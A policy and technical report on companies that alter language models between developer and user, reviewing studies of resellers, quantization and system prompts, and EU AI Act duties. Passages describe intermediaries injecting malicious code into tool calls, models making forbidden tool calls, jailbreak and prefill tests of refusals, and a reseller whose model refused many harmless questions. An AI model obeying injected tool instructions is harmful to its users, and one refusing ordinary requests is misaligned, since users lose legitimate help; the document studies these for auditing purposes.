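# Transparency obligations for companies that alter AI models between developer and user

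## The companies between an AI developer and its users

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the program on a huge body of text. The program handles text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and sellers usually charge by the token. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, and anyone with enough computing power can download these open weights, run the model and change it.

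Many customers never deal with the developer and buy from an intermediary instead. An intermediary is any company that passes a model's service from its developer to a user and can change it on the way. A host runs a model on its own or rented computers and sells access to it. An aggregator offers many models through one interface and chooses which host answers each request. A reseller sells access it has bought from someone else. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product. The official endpoint is the developer's own paid service, where there is one.

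Many companies can host the same popular open-weight model. In late 2025 the Chinese measurement service AI Ping listed 29 companies selling access to models, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Li, He and colleagues (2026) used AI Ping's data in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* to argue that a model's name does not identify what a customer is buying. They also include the host, the interface, the length of text the service accepts, the price, the speed, the reliability and the date in their definition of the product.

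### One request, there and back

Take an invented firm that sells software to medical clinics. It has built an assistant on an open-weight model, which it buys through an aggregator. A nurse types in a question about a drug, and the following happens:

1. The firm's application puts the question into a request, along with the name of the model, the firm's own instructions, the conversation so far and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. It resends the whole conversation every time, because the model keeps no memory between requests.
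2. The aggregator checks the firm's access key, picks a host, attaches a key that the host will accept and forwards the request.
3. The host's software joins the messages into one long string and cuts the string into tokens.
4. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.
5. The host returns the answer to the aggregator, which records the number of tokens for billing and passes the answer to the application.

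Both companies can read all of this traffic, even though it travels over encrypted connections. Transport layer security (TLS) protects data from eavesdroppers as it travels between two machines, but the machines at each end can read it. The application's connection ends at the aggregator, which decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the host. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what is in plain text at the aggregator: prompts, answers, any passwords in the traffic, and tool calls, which are structured instructions from the model asking the application to do something, such as run a command.

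A digital signature could in principle reveal tampering. The host or developer would sign the answer, and the application would check that nobody had edited it since. But *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces such a check between the customer and the model.

A host can alter more than an aggregator can. An aggregator can rewrite the messages, change the settings, send the request to another model and edit the answer. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 resellers, points out that an aggregator can also misreport the model's name or the token count. It cannot change the weights on a host's computers. The host can do everything the aggregator can to the traffic that reaches it, and it also controls the weights and the software. The developer of an open-weight model learns nothing about the request. Where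 the weights are secret, the developer or a cloud company it has authorised runs the model and receives whatever the last intermediary forwards, which may not be what the user wrote.

Wu and colleagues note that when a request passes through several intermediaries, the answer may show that something went wrong but not who caused it.

An aggregator's method of choosing hosts can also favor those that alter models to cut costs. According to the documentation page *Models & Routing*, the aggregator OpenRouter by default sets aside hosts with recent outages and then chooses among the cheapest, with odds proportional to the inverse square of the price. A host charging $1 per million tokens is therefore nine times as likely to get a request as one charging $3. If a host cuts its costs by altering the model and halves its price, it becomes four times as likely to be chosen as a rival that does neither.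 For requests that involve tools, OpenRouter instead ranks hosts by speed and by how reliably they complete tool calls.

### Six kinds of alteration

An alteration is any change an intermediary makes to a model's instructions, settings, filters, numerical precision or weights that can change its answers. For convenience, this report also counts substitution, the use of a different model, as an alteration. The six kinds run roughly from changes to the text around the model to changes to the model itself.

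The lightest alteration is an added system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message and usually out of the user's sight. A host might add one that tells the model to keep answers short and to recommend seeing a doctor. Such additions can help. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government site of that name where people compare models, reports that one model, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably with the others.

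Filters work on the text sent to the model or the text it returns. An input filter might give a stock refusal to any question that mentions an overdose, without passing the question to the model. An output filter might remove a dosage from the model's answer. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, lists this kind of redaction among the ordinary functions of the software between customers and models, along with filling in default settings, rewriting prompts and inserting policy text.

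Changes to generation settings and chat templates are easier to overlook. One common setting is temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token; a host that lowers it gets more predictable answers. Another is the length limit. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent truncation" for cases where an intermediary applies a hidden limit and drops part of the conversation or the answer without saying so. The chat template is the pattern of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and a model trained on one pattern may do badly with another. *DiFR* (2025) compared several hosts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy and found that two, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older template with an older system prompt.

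Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves the host memory and money at some risk to accuracy. A 16-bit weight can take any of 65,536 values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16, usually with a shared scale for each small block of weights. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 35, before the overhead for the scales, so the host needs far fewer expensive chips.

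Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights. For example, a host might train a general model on medical questions and answers so that it sounds more like a clinician. Unlike quantization, fine-tuning is meant to change how the model behaves, but nothing forces the host to sell the result under a different name.

In a substitution, the customer asks for one model and gets another, typically a smaller, cheaper model than the one on the invoice. It isn't always clear what counts as a substitution. Li and colleagues distinguish claims about the exact weights from claims about a named variant and claims about a whole model family. A host that advertises only the family name and serves last year's variant has arguably not made a substitution, but a customer who tested this year's variant would disagree.

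### Features, mistakes and deception

None of the six is wrongful in itself. For example, OpenRouter lets customers list fallback models in order of preference, and tries the next one if the first is down, the text is too long or a moderation system flags the request. The response includes the name of the model that answered, and the customer pays that model's price. The customer may get a different model from their first choice, but they agreed to this and can check which model answered.

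Even an official endpoint can do more than run the weights. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, tidies up the identifiers of earlier tool calls before its K2 model reads them, and uses a component called the Enforcer to stop the model from calling tools that the customer has not offered. A host that downloads K2 and runs it faithfully, but without those additions, will give different results from Moonshot's own service. It is debatable which of the two is the "unaltered" model, but comparisons usually take the official endpoint as the reference because that is what the developer sells under the model's name.

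Mistakes can do as much damage as deliberate changes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports a test of Kimi K2 on about 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while K2 running on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, produced 218. The weights were fine, but vLLM was discarding a parameter that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. Two smaller mismatches made the problem worse. Repairs to the template raised the count to roughly a thousand. A customer of a host with this bug would have concluded that K2 was bad at using tools, or that the host was selling a different model under K2's name.

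Developers make such mistakes too, and authorised channels can pass them on. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing bug that, from August 5, 2025, sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change then made the bug worse, and it affected 16% of requests at its peak, during one hour on August 31. It also affected customers who used the model through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, where the share peaked at 0.18%. Some users had evidently suspected a deliberate downgrade, since Anthropic denied one. "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," it wrote, and Willison (2025) quoted the passage approvingly. Users could not confirm the denial from the model's answers alone.

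Some intermediaries do deceive users. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports a study in which 1 of 28 paid intermediaries and 8 of 400 free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. This is very clear evidence of deception, since no plausible bug would do that. A vague or wrong answer is much weaker evidence, because an added prompt, a 4-bit copy, a broken template or a smaller model can each produce one. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, in which Moonshot's team explains why it publishes tests for hosts, traces many complaints about its K2 Thinking model to misused generation settings. It warns that trust in open models will collapse if users cannot tell a model's defects from problems caused by a host's engineering.

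*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, handles this problem most carefully. It treats the cause of a difference in behaviour as unknown, and reports evidence of substitution only when the answers match the characteristic pattern of a specific other model. If the seller advertised that model under a different name, the paper calls this a deceptive model claim, but adds that even this does not establish what the operator intended. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that a difference from the official endpoint is not a breach of contract if the seller disclosed the change that causes it. An investigator therefore needs the terms of sale and the operator's records, as well as the answers, to tell a feature from a mistake or a fraud.

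### Authorised, documented and undocumented sellers

How much of that information exists depends on where the customer buys. Cloud channels such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock are run by identifiable companies with published terms, and they sell a developer's models with the developer's agreement. Aggregators such as OpenRouter sell access to many hosts and disclose which one served a request. Other resellers don't document where their access comes from, and many don't identify themselves.

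Studies call resellers relays. They call a reseller a shadow API if its source is undocumented and it bypasses the developer's regional limits. Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities ran 15 of them, and only one of the 17 had a valid corporate registration. Eleven used free software that anyone can install to resell access, mainly OneAPI and its derivative NewAPI. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. Many customers worked in places such as China, where OpenAI does not sell directly, so they were not necessarily careless.

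A record of the companies a model passes through is useful, but it doesn't show what the last one does to the model. The *compar:IA* team aimed to offer visitors full-precision or high-quality quantized models, but still warned that some hosts, notably ones reached through OpenRouter, may serve lower-precision copies without explicitly disclosing it. Authorisation also helps less with open-weight models. Anyone may download the weights and host them, so there may be no agreement with the developer for a customer to ask about.

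### What the clinic-software firm can see

The invented firm uses a model with 70 billion weights, which the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens and published at 16 bits. The aggregator tells the firm which host answers its requests, but not that the host has made four changes. The host serves the model at 4 bits, adds a 1,500-token system prompt (about 1,100 English words), filters some medical topics and has fine-tuned the weights on 1 billion tokens. The fine-tuning text is one part in 15,000 of the original training text, but that ratio is a poor guide to how much the answers have changed.

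The firm can look up a record of each request. OpenRouter's *Get request & usage metadata for a generation* shows that such a record typically holds the model's name, the host's name, the time taken, the cost, the reason the answer ended, any failed attempts at other hosts, and token counts "as reported by provider". The record has no field for a prompt the host added, the host's filters, numerical precision or fine-tuning.

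| The host's change | What the firm can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | At most, the precision the host has declared to the aggregator | Whether the declaration is true |
| 1,500-token prompt | Perhaps an unexpectedly high input count | The wording |
| Filter on medical topics | Refusals and gaps in answers | Whether the model or the filter refused, and the list of topics |
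| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | The original model's name | That it happened, and on what text |

The added prompt is the most likely of the four to leave a trace. According to OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting*, every response includes input and output token counts made with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The firm can download the same tokenizer and check the input count. If requests of 200 and 20 tokens are recorded as 1,700 and 1,520, someone is probably adding a fixed block of 1,500 tokens. This check fails if the host leaves its own prompt out of the count, and a surplus does not prove that there is a hidden prompt. Wu and colleagues found five resellers that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint for identical requests, but could not determine whether the resellers had added text or only altered the counts.

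The firm can tell an aggregator like OpenRouter to use only hosts that run the model at a given precision, such as 16 bits. The filter relies on a label for each host's precision, and that label can be "unknown". The firm can also require a single named host and turn off fallbacks, which would at least keep its requests from moving between differently altered copies of the model.

The aggregator knows little more. It can see what it sent to the host and what came back, but not the prompt, the filter or the weights, which the host controls. The developer does not know about the arrangement. Of the four organisations involved, only the host has the full list of changes, and it is the one that could lose business by publishing it.

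## How much hidden changes alter a model's behaviour

Customers have to judge from outside whether a host's hidden changes matter, and two kinds of research can help them. In field studies, researchers buy access from real intermediaries and compare the answers with those of the official endpoint. This shows how large the total difference is, but rarely what caused it. In laboratory experiments, researchers change only one thing, such as the numerical precision. These experiments can establish causes, but most of them use models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

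### Twenty resellers compared with the official services

In October 2026 Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. They compared the ten that charged less than 95% of the official price on average with the other ten, of which nine charged about the official price and one charged more.

The researchers wanted questions that the advertised models would answer correctly and a cheaper substitute would get wrong. They tested 96 candidates on the official models and three cheaper ones, then kept 25 for each official model. Some were about recent events, and others were tasks near the limit of what the models can do. The researchers put each question to the reseller and the official endpoint five times, for up to 125 scored answers from each. They flagged a reseller if its share of correct answers differed significantly from the official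 share for at least one model, and accepted somewhat weaker statistical evidence if the gap was at least 20 points.

The test flagged 7 of the 10 cheap resellers and 2 of the 10 others, both of which charged the official price. If price and flags were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which misses the customary 5% threshold. A stricter count, which required a flag under four different scoring methods, included 7 cheap resellers and 1 other (p = 0.02). But the researchers added that count after the first had missed the threshold, and they warn readers not to treat it as stronger evidence. The sample also wasn't random. The researchers found resellers through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches, and enlarged the sample after a pilot with four cheap ones. A low price is a reason to check a reseller more carefully, but it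 doesn't reliably predict a flag.

The flagged gaps varied widely. On the Opus questions, one cheap reseller scored 40.9% where the official service scored 100%. The smallest flagged gap was 5.6 points, on Astra. The gaps overstate what a customer would notice in everyday work, because the researchers chose questions that cheaper models fail. They can also understate a change, because a closely related cheaper model can sometimes pass.

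The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 combinations of reseller and model. The test flagged nine combinations both times, five only the first time, two only the second time, and 19 neither time. Some of these seven changes are probably noise, because three of the five combinations flagged only the first time had initial gaps under 9 points, and the official services' scores varied by 3 or 4 points between collections. When the researchers applied the same statistical correction to both rounds, six labels changed instead of seven.

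Other changes are too large to dismiss. One cheap reseller's shortfall against the official service shrank from 24 points to 3 on Astra but stayed at about 25 on Opus. A reseller charging the official price went from no shortfall on Astra to one of 25 points. Some of its wrong answers said that Super Bowl LX, played in February 2026, had not yet happened, while other attempts at the same question were correct. Sending some requests to an older model would produce this pattern. At another reseller, 29 of 135 Opus responses were refusals of harmless questions, compared with one from the official service. The researchers found no difference once they excluded the refusals. A filter or an overcautious added prompt could cause this without any change of model.

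### Forbidden tool calls and injected code

A reseller's model can pass a knowledge test and still disobey instructions. Wu and colleagues included a dummy tool in some requests and told the model not to use it. In the first round, four resellers returned 30 calls to it, 24 of them from one reseller. A fifth returned two web-search calls although the request had offered no tools. The official services returned no tool calls in either round, and the resellers returned none in the second.

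The researchers did not execute any of the calls, and they could not tell whether a reseller or the model behind it had caused the forbidden ones. Calls to a dummy tool are harmless, but if the clinic's assistant could write to patient records, the firm's application would need its own check to block forbidden calls.

Wu and colleagues also asked for ordinary code and setup instructions, then searched the replies for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. They found no confirmed injections in 3,332 responses. If the responses were independent, this would put the rate of confirmable injections below 0.09% with 95% confidence. However, the test did not include long conversations, passwords or tools that really run, and an attacker could wait for any of these before injecting anything. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier study that found a few intermediaries inserting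 malicious code.

### What the extra tokens cost

Official price lists show what the five resellers' surplus of 4,200 to 60,000 input tokens per request would cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, or $1 if they are cached, meaning that the service has recently processed the same text and can reuse the work. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists $5 and $0.50 for Opus 5. The surplus was about 4,200 to 4,400 tokens on Astra at four resellers and nearly 60,000 on Opus at the fifth, so the extra cost at official prices would be roughly as follows:

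| Extra tokens per request | Model | Extra cost if all are cached | Extra cost if none are cached | Extra cost of 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.42 cents | 4.2 cents | $420 to $4,200 |
| 60,000 | Claude Opus 5 | 3 cents | 30 cents | $3,000 to $30,000 |

The resellers reported most of the extra tokens as cached, so the lower figures are more accurate. They would be lower still on the newer Opus 5.5, where 60,000 cached tokens would cost 1.2 cents at Anthropic's price of $0.20 per million.

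Extra tokens can cancel out a discount on input. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens and a reseller reported 4,418, of which 4,224 were cached. The reseller's rates were 85% below OpenAI's, but its input charge was about 0.09 cents, roughly two and a half times the official one. The whole request was probably still cheaper, because the reseller's discount also applied to the output, which costs far more per token.

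The cached tokens are good reason to suspect a hidden prompt, since a service can cache text that opens every request. Three resellers reported exactly 4,224 cached tokens on the same question, so they may share a supplier or use the same software. The reseller with the surplus of nearly 60,000 tokens seemed to send requests through a wrapper made for a coding program, and such programs can have very long instructions and tool descriptions.

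But each reseller writes its own usage report, and it is easier to add 4,224 to the reported count than to add 4,224 tokens to a prompt. Three resellers reported fewer tokens than the official service on Opus, so their counts can be too low as well as too high. Six resellers let the researchers read their account balances, and in every case the charges matched the reported usage to the cent. One of the six was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers paid for the extra tokens, but only a record of what the reseller sent onward could show whether any model processed them.

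### Three shadow APIs under closer examination

Zhang and colleagues measured a more worrying fall in accuracy. From the 17 shadow APIs they had found in use in 187 papers, they chose three popular ones and tested eight models on each, a total of 24 endpoints, between September and December 2025. On MedQA, a set of questions based on the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official endpoint and about 37% through all three shadow APIs. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the shadow APIs than through the official endpoint. Many other endpoints scored much closer to the official results. One of the three services lost an average of only 2.6 points across two mathematics and science benchmarks.

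The researchers also tried to identify the models with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one on sale. Another three matched the right model, but less closely than the official endpoint did.

A fingerprint match is only probable evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six of their own endpoints, where they knew which model was answering, and it wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate one would expect about one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints, so random error is unlikely to explain all 11 failures. Some of the individual matches are still hard to believe. GPT-5 at two services matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but its score on a difficult mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 points.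 A model that small should have done far worse. Four of the 11 failures matched a larger or newer model than the one named, which a service trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute.

An ordinary benchmark may miss a substitution. The model that one service offered as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, so the researchers tested Qwen and GPT-4o-mini directly. Qwen scored 42.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%, but 3.3% on the mathematics competition, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

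Gemini-2.5-flash, whose MedQA score collapsed, passed the fingerprint test at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the real model but disabled or cut short its thinking, the text it generates to work through a problem before answering. If they are right, a changed setting did more damage than most of the suspected substitutions. The falls in its score at the three services were within a point of one another, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier, but Zhang and colleagues could not identify it.

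A safety researcher who relied on a shadow API would sometimes have underestimated the risk from the official model. Under one attack meant to make models ignore their safety training, official Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the shadow versions scored about 0.67.

These measurements cover three services, and the other 14 may be better or worse. Price did not predict the loss of accuracy among the 24 endpoints, and the result from the 20 resellers was borderline, so price is a poor guide to what a customer will get.

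### Quantization

Eight-bit versions of models usually perform almost as well as 16-bit ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares the two. The model with 32 billion weights averaged 89.6% on seven benchmarks at 8 bits and 89.5% at 16. The 8-bit version of the 375-billion-weight model scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit version on every benchmark, while the 7-billion-weight model lost 1.2 points on average. The benchmarks used short texts, so they don't measure how the 8-bit versions perform on very long ones.

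At 4 bits, the loss depends more on the task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 82.0% on school mathematics problems, down from 85.8%. On a broad test of knowledge, its score dropped from 57.7% to 56.4%, which is within the reported margin of error. A host that ran only the knowledge test would have missed the larger loss.

Refusals are less predictable. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 45 quantized versions of six models, none with more than about 7 billion weights. Eleven of them used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of making 4-bit copies. In 7 of those 11, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while a general measure of answer quality held steady or improved. A customer who tested only quality would probably have approved all seven. The worst case was a Llama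 model with 1 billion weights. In versions made with Q4_K_M, a roughly 4-bit recipe from the free program llama.cpp, refusals changed by less than 3 points when judged by another language model.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found effects in both directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals, while its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance did not reflect better judgement.

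Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, became easier to push into harmful answers. Kaya supplied the first few words of a cooperative reply and let the model finish it. A judge model classified 18.0% of the original's replies as harmful, compared with 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. Based on human labels, the increase was larger, at 19.4 percentage points (confidence interval 6 to 33). A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either test.

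At 8-bit precision, none of the three models showed a significant change in its overall rate of harmful answers. The judge's verdict still changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, about as often in one direction as in the other. If a customer sees one answer change after a host switches precision, that is therefore weak evidence that the overall rate has changed. It takes a few hundred prompts to distinguish a real shift from these individual changes.

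Kaya also investigated why 4-bit copies differ. Rounding moves each weight slightly, so Kaya moved the weights by the same total amount in random patterns. On average, these random changes had almost no effect. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour, and halving them produced a little over half of the change in Llama. So the effect depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which varies with the method and the software.

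Differences in quantization method help explain why studies disagree. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 23 points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's standard 4-bit copy of the same model refused more. The two studies also used different prompts and software. Both found that Q4_K_M had little effect on refusals. A host that discloses only "4-bit" omits the quantization method, which matters most for refusals.

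According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), quantization usually improved scores on an English test of stereotypes but tended to increase bias on ambiguous questions, particularly in other languages. Nearly all the quantization methods also made models less safe on a multilingual set of harmful prompts, especially in Korean. An English test won't be enough for a clinic whose patients write in several languages.

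The clinic's model has 70 billion weights, about ten times as many as the largest model in these refusal experiments. Larger models lost less accuracy in the K2-Horizon tests, but their refusals may not be equally robust, and this would need checking.

### Fine-tuning

Researchers have known since 2023 that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training text is harmless. The size of the effect depends on the text, the amount of training and how far each step moves the weights, so there is no typical figure to compare with those for quantization. Field studies can't supply one either because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, tests of a service's answers cannot show whether an unfamiliar model is a fine-tuned, quantized or updated version of the original.

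In Kaya's experiment, random changes to the weights mostly cancelled out, while changes in one particular pattern shifted the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in a pattern that changes the answers. The clinic's host may have improved its model's medical vocabulary but made it more likely to recommend a dangerous dose. The host could find out only by asking the model the same questions before and after the training, including questions it should refuse.

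### Added system prompts

The best measurements of system prompts' effects concern bias. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that they were talking to a member of one of 50 demographic groups, then asked for descriptions of all 50. This information was either in the system prompt or in the user's message. A separate program scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1.

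For each group described, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative descriptions given to different audiences. They averaged these gaps, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts:

| Model | Extra gap with the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
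| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o-mini | -0.003 |

The effect was substantial for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and essentially zero for GPT-4o-mini. The differences were generally smaller when the researchers hinted at the user's identity through tastes and habits instead of stating it.

The comparison is flawed because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message did not. Some of the difference may therefore come from the wording and not from its position. This hardly matters for a customer, since a host that adds a prompt chooses both its wording and its position.

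Neumann and colleagues also asked the models to rank four cases competing for a scarce resource. For five of the six models, information about the user moved the rankings further from the baseline when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. In one example about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the patients ranked second and third depending on whether the system prompt or the user's message identified the user, who was not one of the patients, as Black.

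The study did not measure accuracy or refusals, but an early pilot by Wu and colleagues hints at an effect on accuracy. Opus answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when they told it to decline questions it could not answer, and 20 of 40 after they removed that instruction. They also adjusted their scoring during the pilot, and they don't claim that the instruction caused the whole difference. Still, the clinic's host could plausibly lower its model's accuracy by adding one well-meant sentence about caution.

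### Alterations ranked by evidence of harm

The ranking below reflects the size of the measured effect and how firmly researchers have tied it to the alteration. Faulty templates come first because engineers found the cause in Kimi K2, fixed it and recovered most of the lost valid tool calls. Substitution comes second because, although a weaker model can do harm, it is hard to prove that a particular seller has used one. Fine-tuning ranks below system prompts only because its effects are harder to pin down, so the clinic-software firm should treat its host's fine-tuning as an unknown risk rather than a small one.

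| Rank | Alteration | Strongest evidence of harm | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty template or changed settings | Valid tool calls fell from 1,286 to 218 | The clearest case involves one model and one serving program |
| 2 | Substitution | 11 points lower in a mathematics competition | Nearly equal on science questions; fingerprints can be wrong |
| 3 | 4-bit quantization | Refusals fell by up to 68 points | Small models; some methods had little effect |
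| 4 | Added system prompt | Bias gap grew by up to 0.335 | No effect in one model; accuracy barely tested |
| 5 | Fine-tuning | Harmless training text can weaken refusals | No typical effect size |
| 6 | Filters | One reseller refused 29 of 135 harmless requests | The cause may not have been a filter |
| 7 | 8-bit quantization | Average accuracy fell by 1.2 points in a small model | Almost no loss in larger models; no significant shift in refusals |

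## Which duties European Union law attaches to a change

Some of the best-documented harm from altered models comes from changes that involve no further training, such as a broken template or a 4-bit copy. But the European Union's only numerical test for a changed model counts training alone. Finding out what a host or reseller owes its customers in Europe therefore means working through several parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

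The Act has no category for intermediaries. A company's duties depend on its role, and it can have several roles at once. Three questions settle most cases:

1. Has the company changed a general-purpose model so much that it is now the provider of a new one?
2. Has it become the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding the system, substantially modifying it or giving it a new purpose?
3. Whatever the answers, what information must pass to the companies further down the chain and to users?

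The AI Act does not set rules on who pays for damage, which fall mainly under the Product Liability Directive and national law. It also does not change the liability rules in the Digital Services Act.

### Who counts as a provider

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A distributor makes somebody else's AI system available in the EU. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties if they sell there.

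The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. A system is a working product, which may contain a model along with an interface, instructions and filters. The clinic assistant is a system. The firm sells it under its own name, so under the Act the firm is its provider and the clinics are its deployers. The developer is the provider of the model inside it.

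The host and the aggregator are harder to classify. Running somebody else's weights does not make a company the model's provider. In one example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. Selling the model under a new name does not seem to make a company the provider either, since the definition also requires it to have developed or commissioned the model.

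If a developer has clearly ruled out any use of its model in the EU, anyone who builds the model into a system and sells that system there counts, in the Commission's view, as the model's provider. The firm could therefore take on a model provider's duties without having trained anything, so it should check the licence early.

### The one-third threshold

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify what kind of modification creates a new model. The Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.

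As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. A company probably becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. A common approximation makes this easy to work out:

compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 is there because, for every token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. For the clinic's model, which has 70 billion weights, the results are:

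- **Original training on 15 trillion tokens:** about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- **One third of that:** about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- **The host's fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens:** about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The fine-tuning is about 5,000 times too small. The number of weights cancels out because it is the same in both calculations, so the host would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount. Even if the host trained on its own billion tokens ten times, the fine-tuning would still be about 500 times too small.

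If a company does not know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced class. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ operations, the level above which the Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose.

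| Threshold | Operations | Tokens needed to reach it with a 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the clinic model's original training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| Fallback for an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| Fallback for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion |

The ordinary fallback threshold is about 63 times lower than the one based on the clinic model's real figures. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore subject companies that modify its model to a lower threshold. This host can't use the fallback because the developer has published the numbers of weights and tokens, but the host's change would be about 79 times below the fallback anyway.

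### Changes that need no training

The host's other three changes use almost no training compute, so none of them is close to meeting the one-third test. A system prompt and a filter need no training compute. Some quantization methods run a small sample of text through the model to choose how to round the weights, but this takes far less compute than the fine-tuning did.

The underlying test might still cover them, because "significant change" refers to the result, not the method. The Commission calls its threshold only "indicative" and wants a case-by-case assessment. It also calls its 10²³ criterion "indicative" and expressly allows exceptions to it in both directions. It describes fine-tuning as just one way of modifying a model. On this reading, a 4-bit copy that had lost much of its ability would be a new model, however little work the host had put in.

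There are good reasons to doubt this. The European Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by the large amount of data that such a modification would use, which is relevant to a provider's copyright policy and public summary of training content. A host that had only quantized a model would have nothing to put in either document. In its answers to common questions, the Commission also describes the threshold as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider, and mentions no other route.

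Prompts and filters are also hard to count as modifications of the model, because they leave the weights unchanged. Quantization changes the weights, but its larger effects were on refusals, which have more to do with systemic risk than with capability. The clinic's model took less than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the Act does not presume that it poses systemic risk. The host has very probably not become a model provider through any of its four changes.

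The wider wording matters more for the most advanced open-weight models. A host could fine-tune one of these to remove its refusals, using far less compute than the threshold, and significantly change the danger it poses. The Commission could then reasonably rely on the underlying test and disregard the compute figure. This would depart from its own published answers, but neither those answers nor the guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

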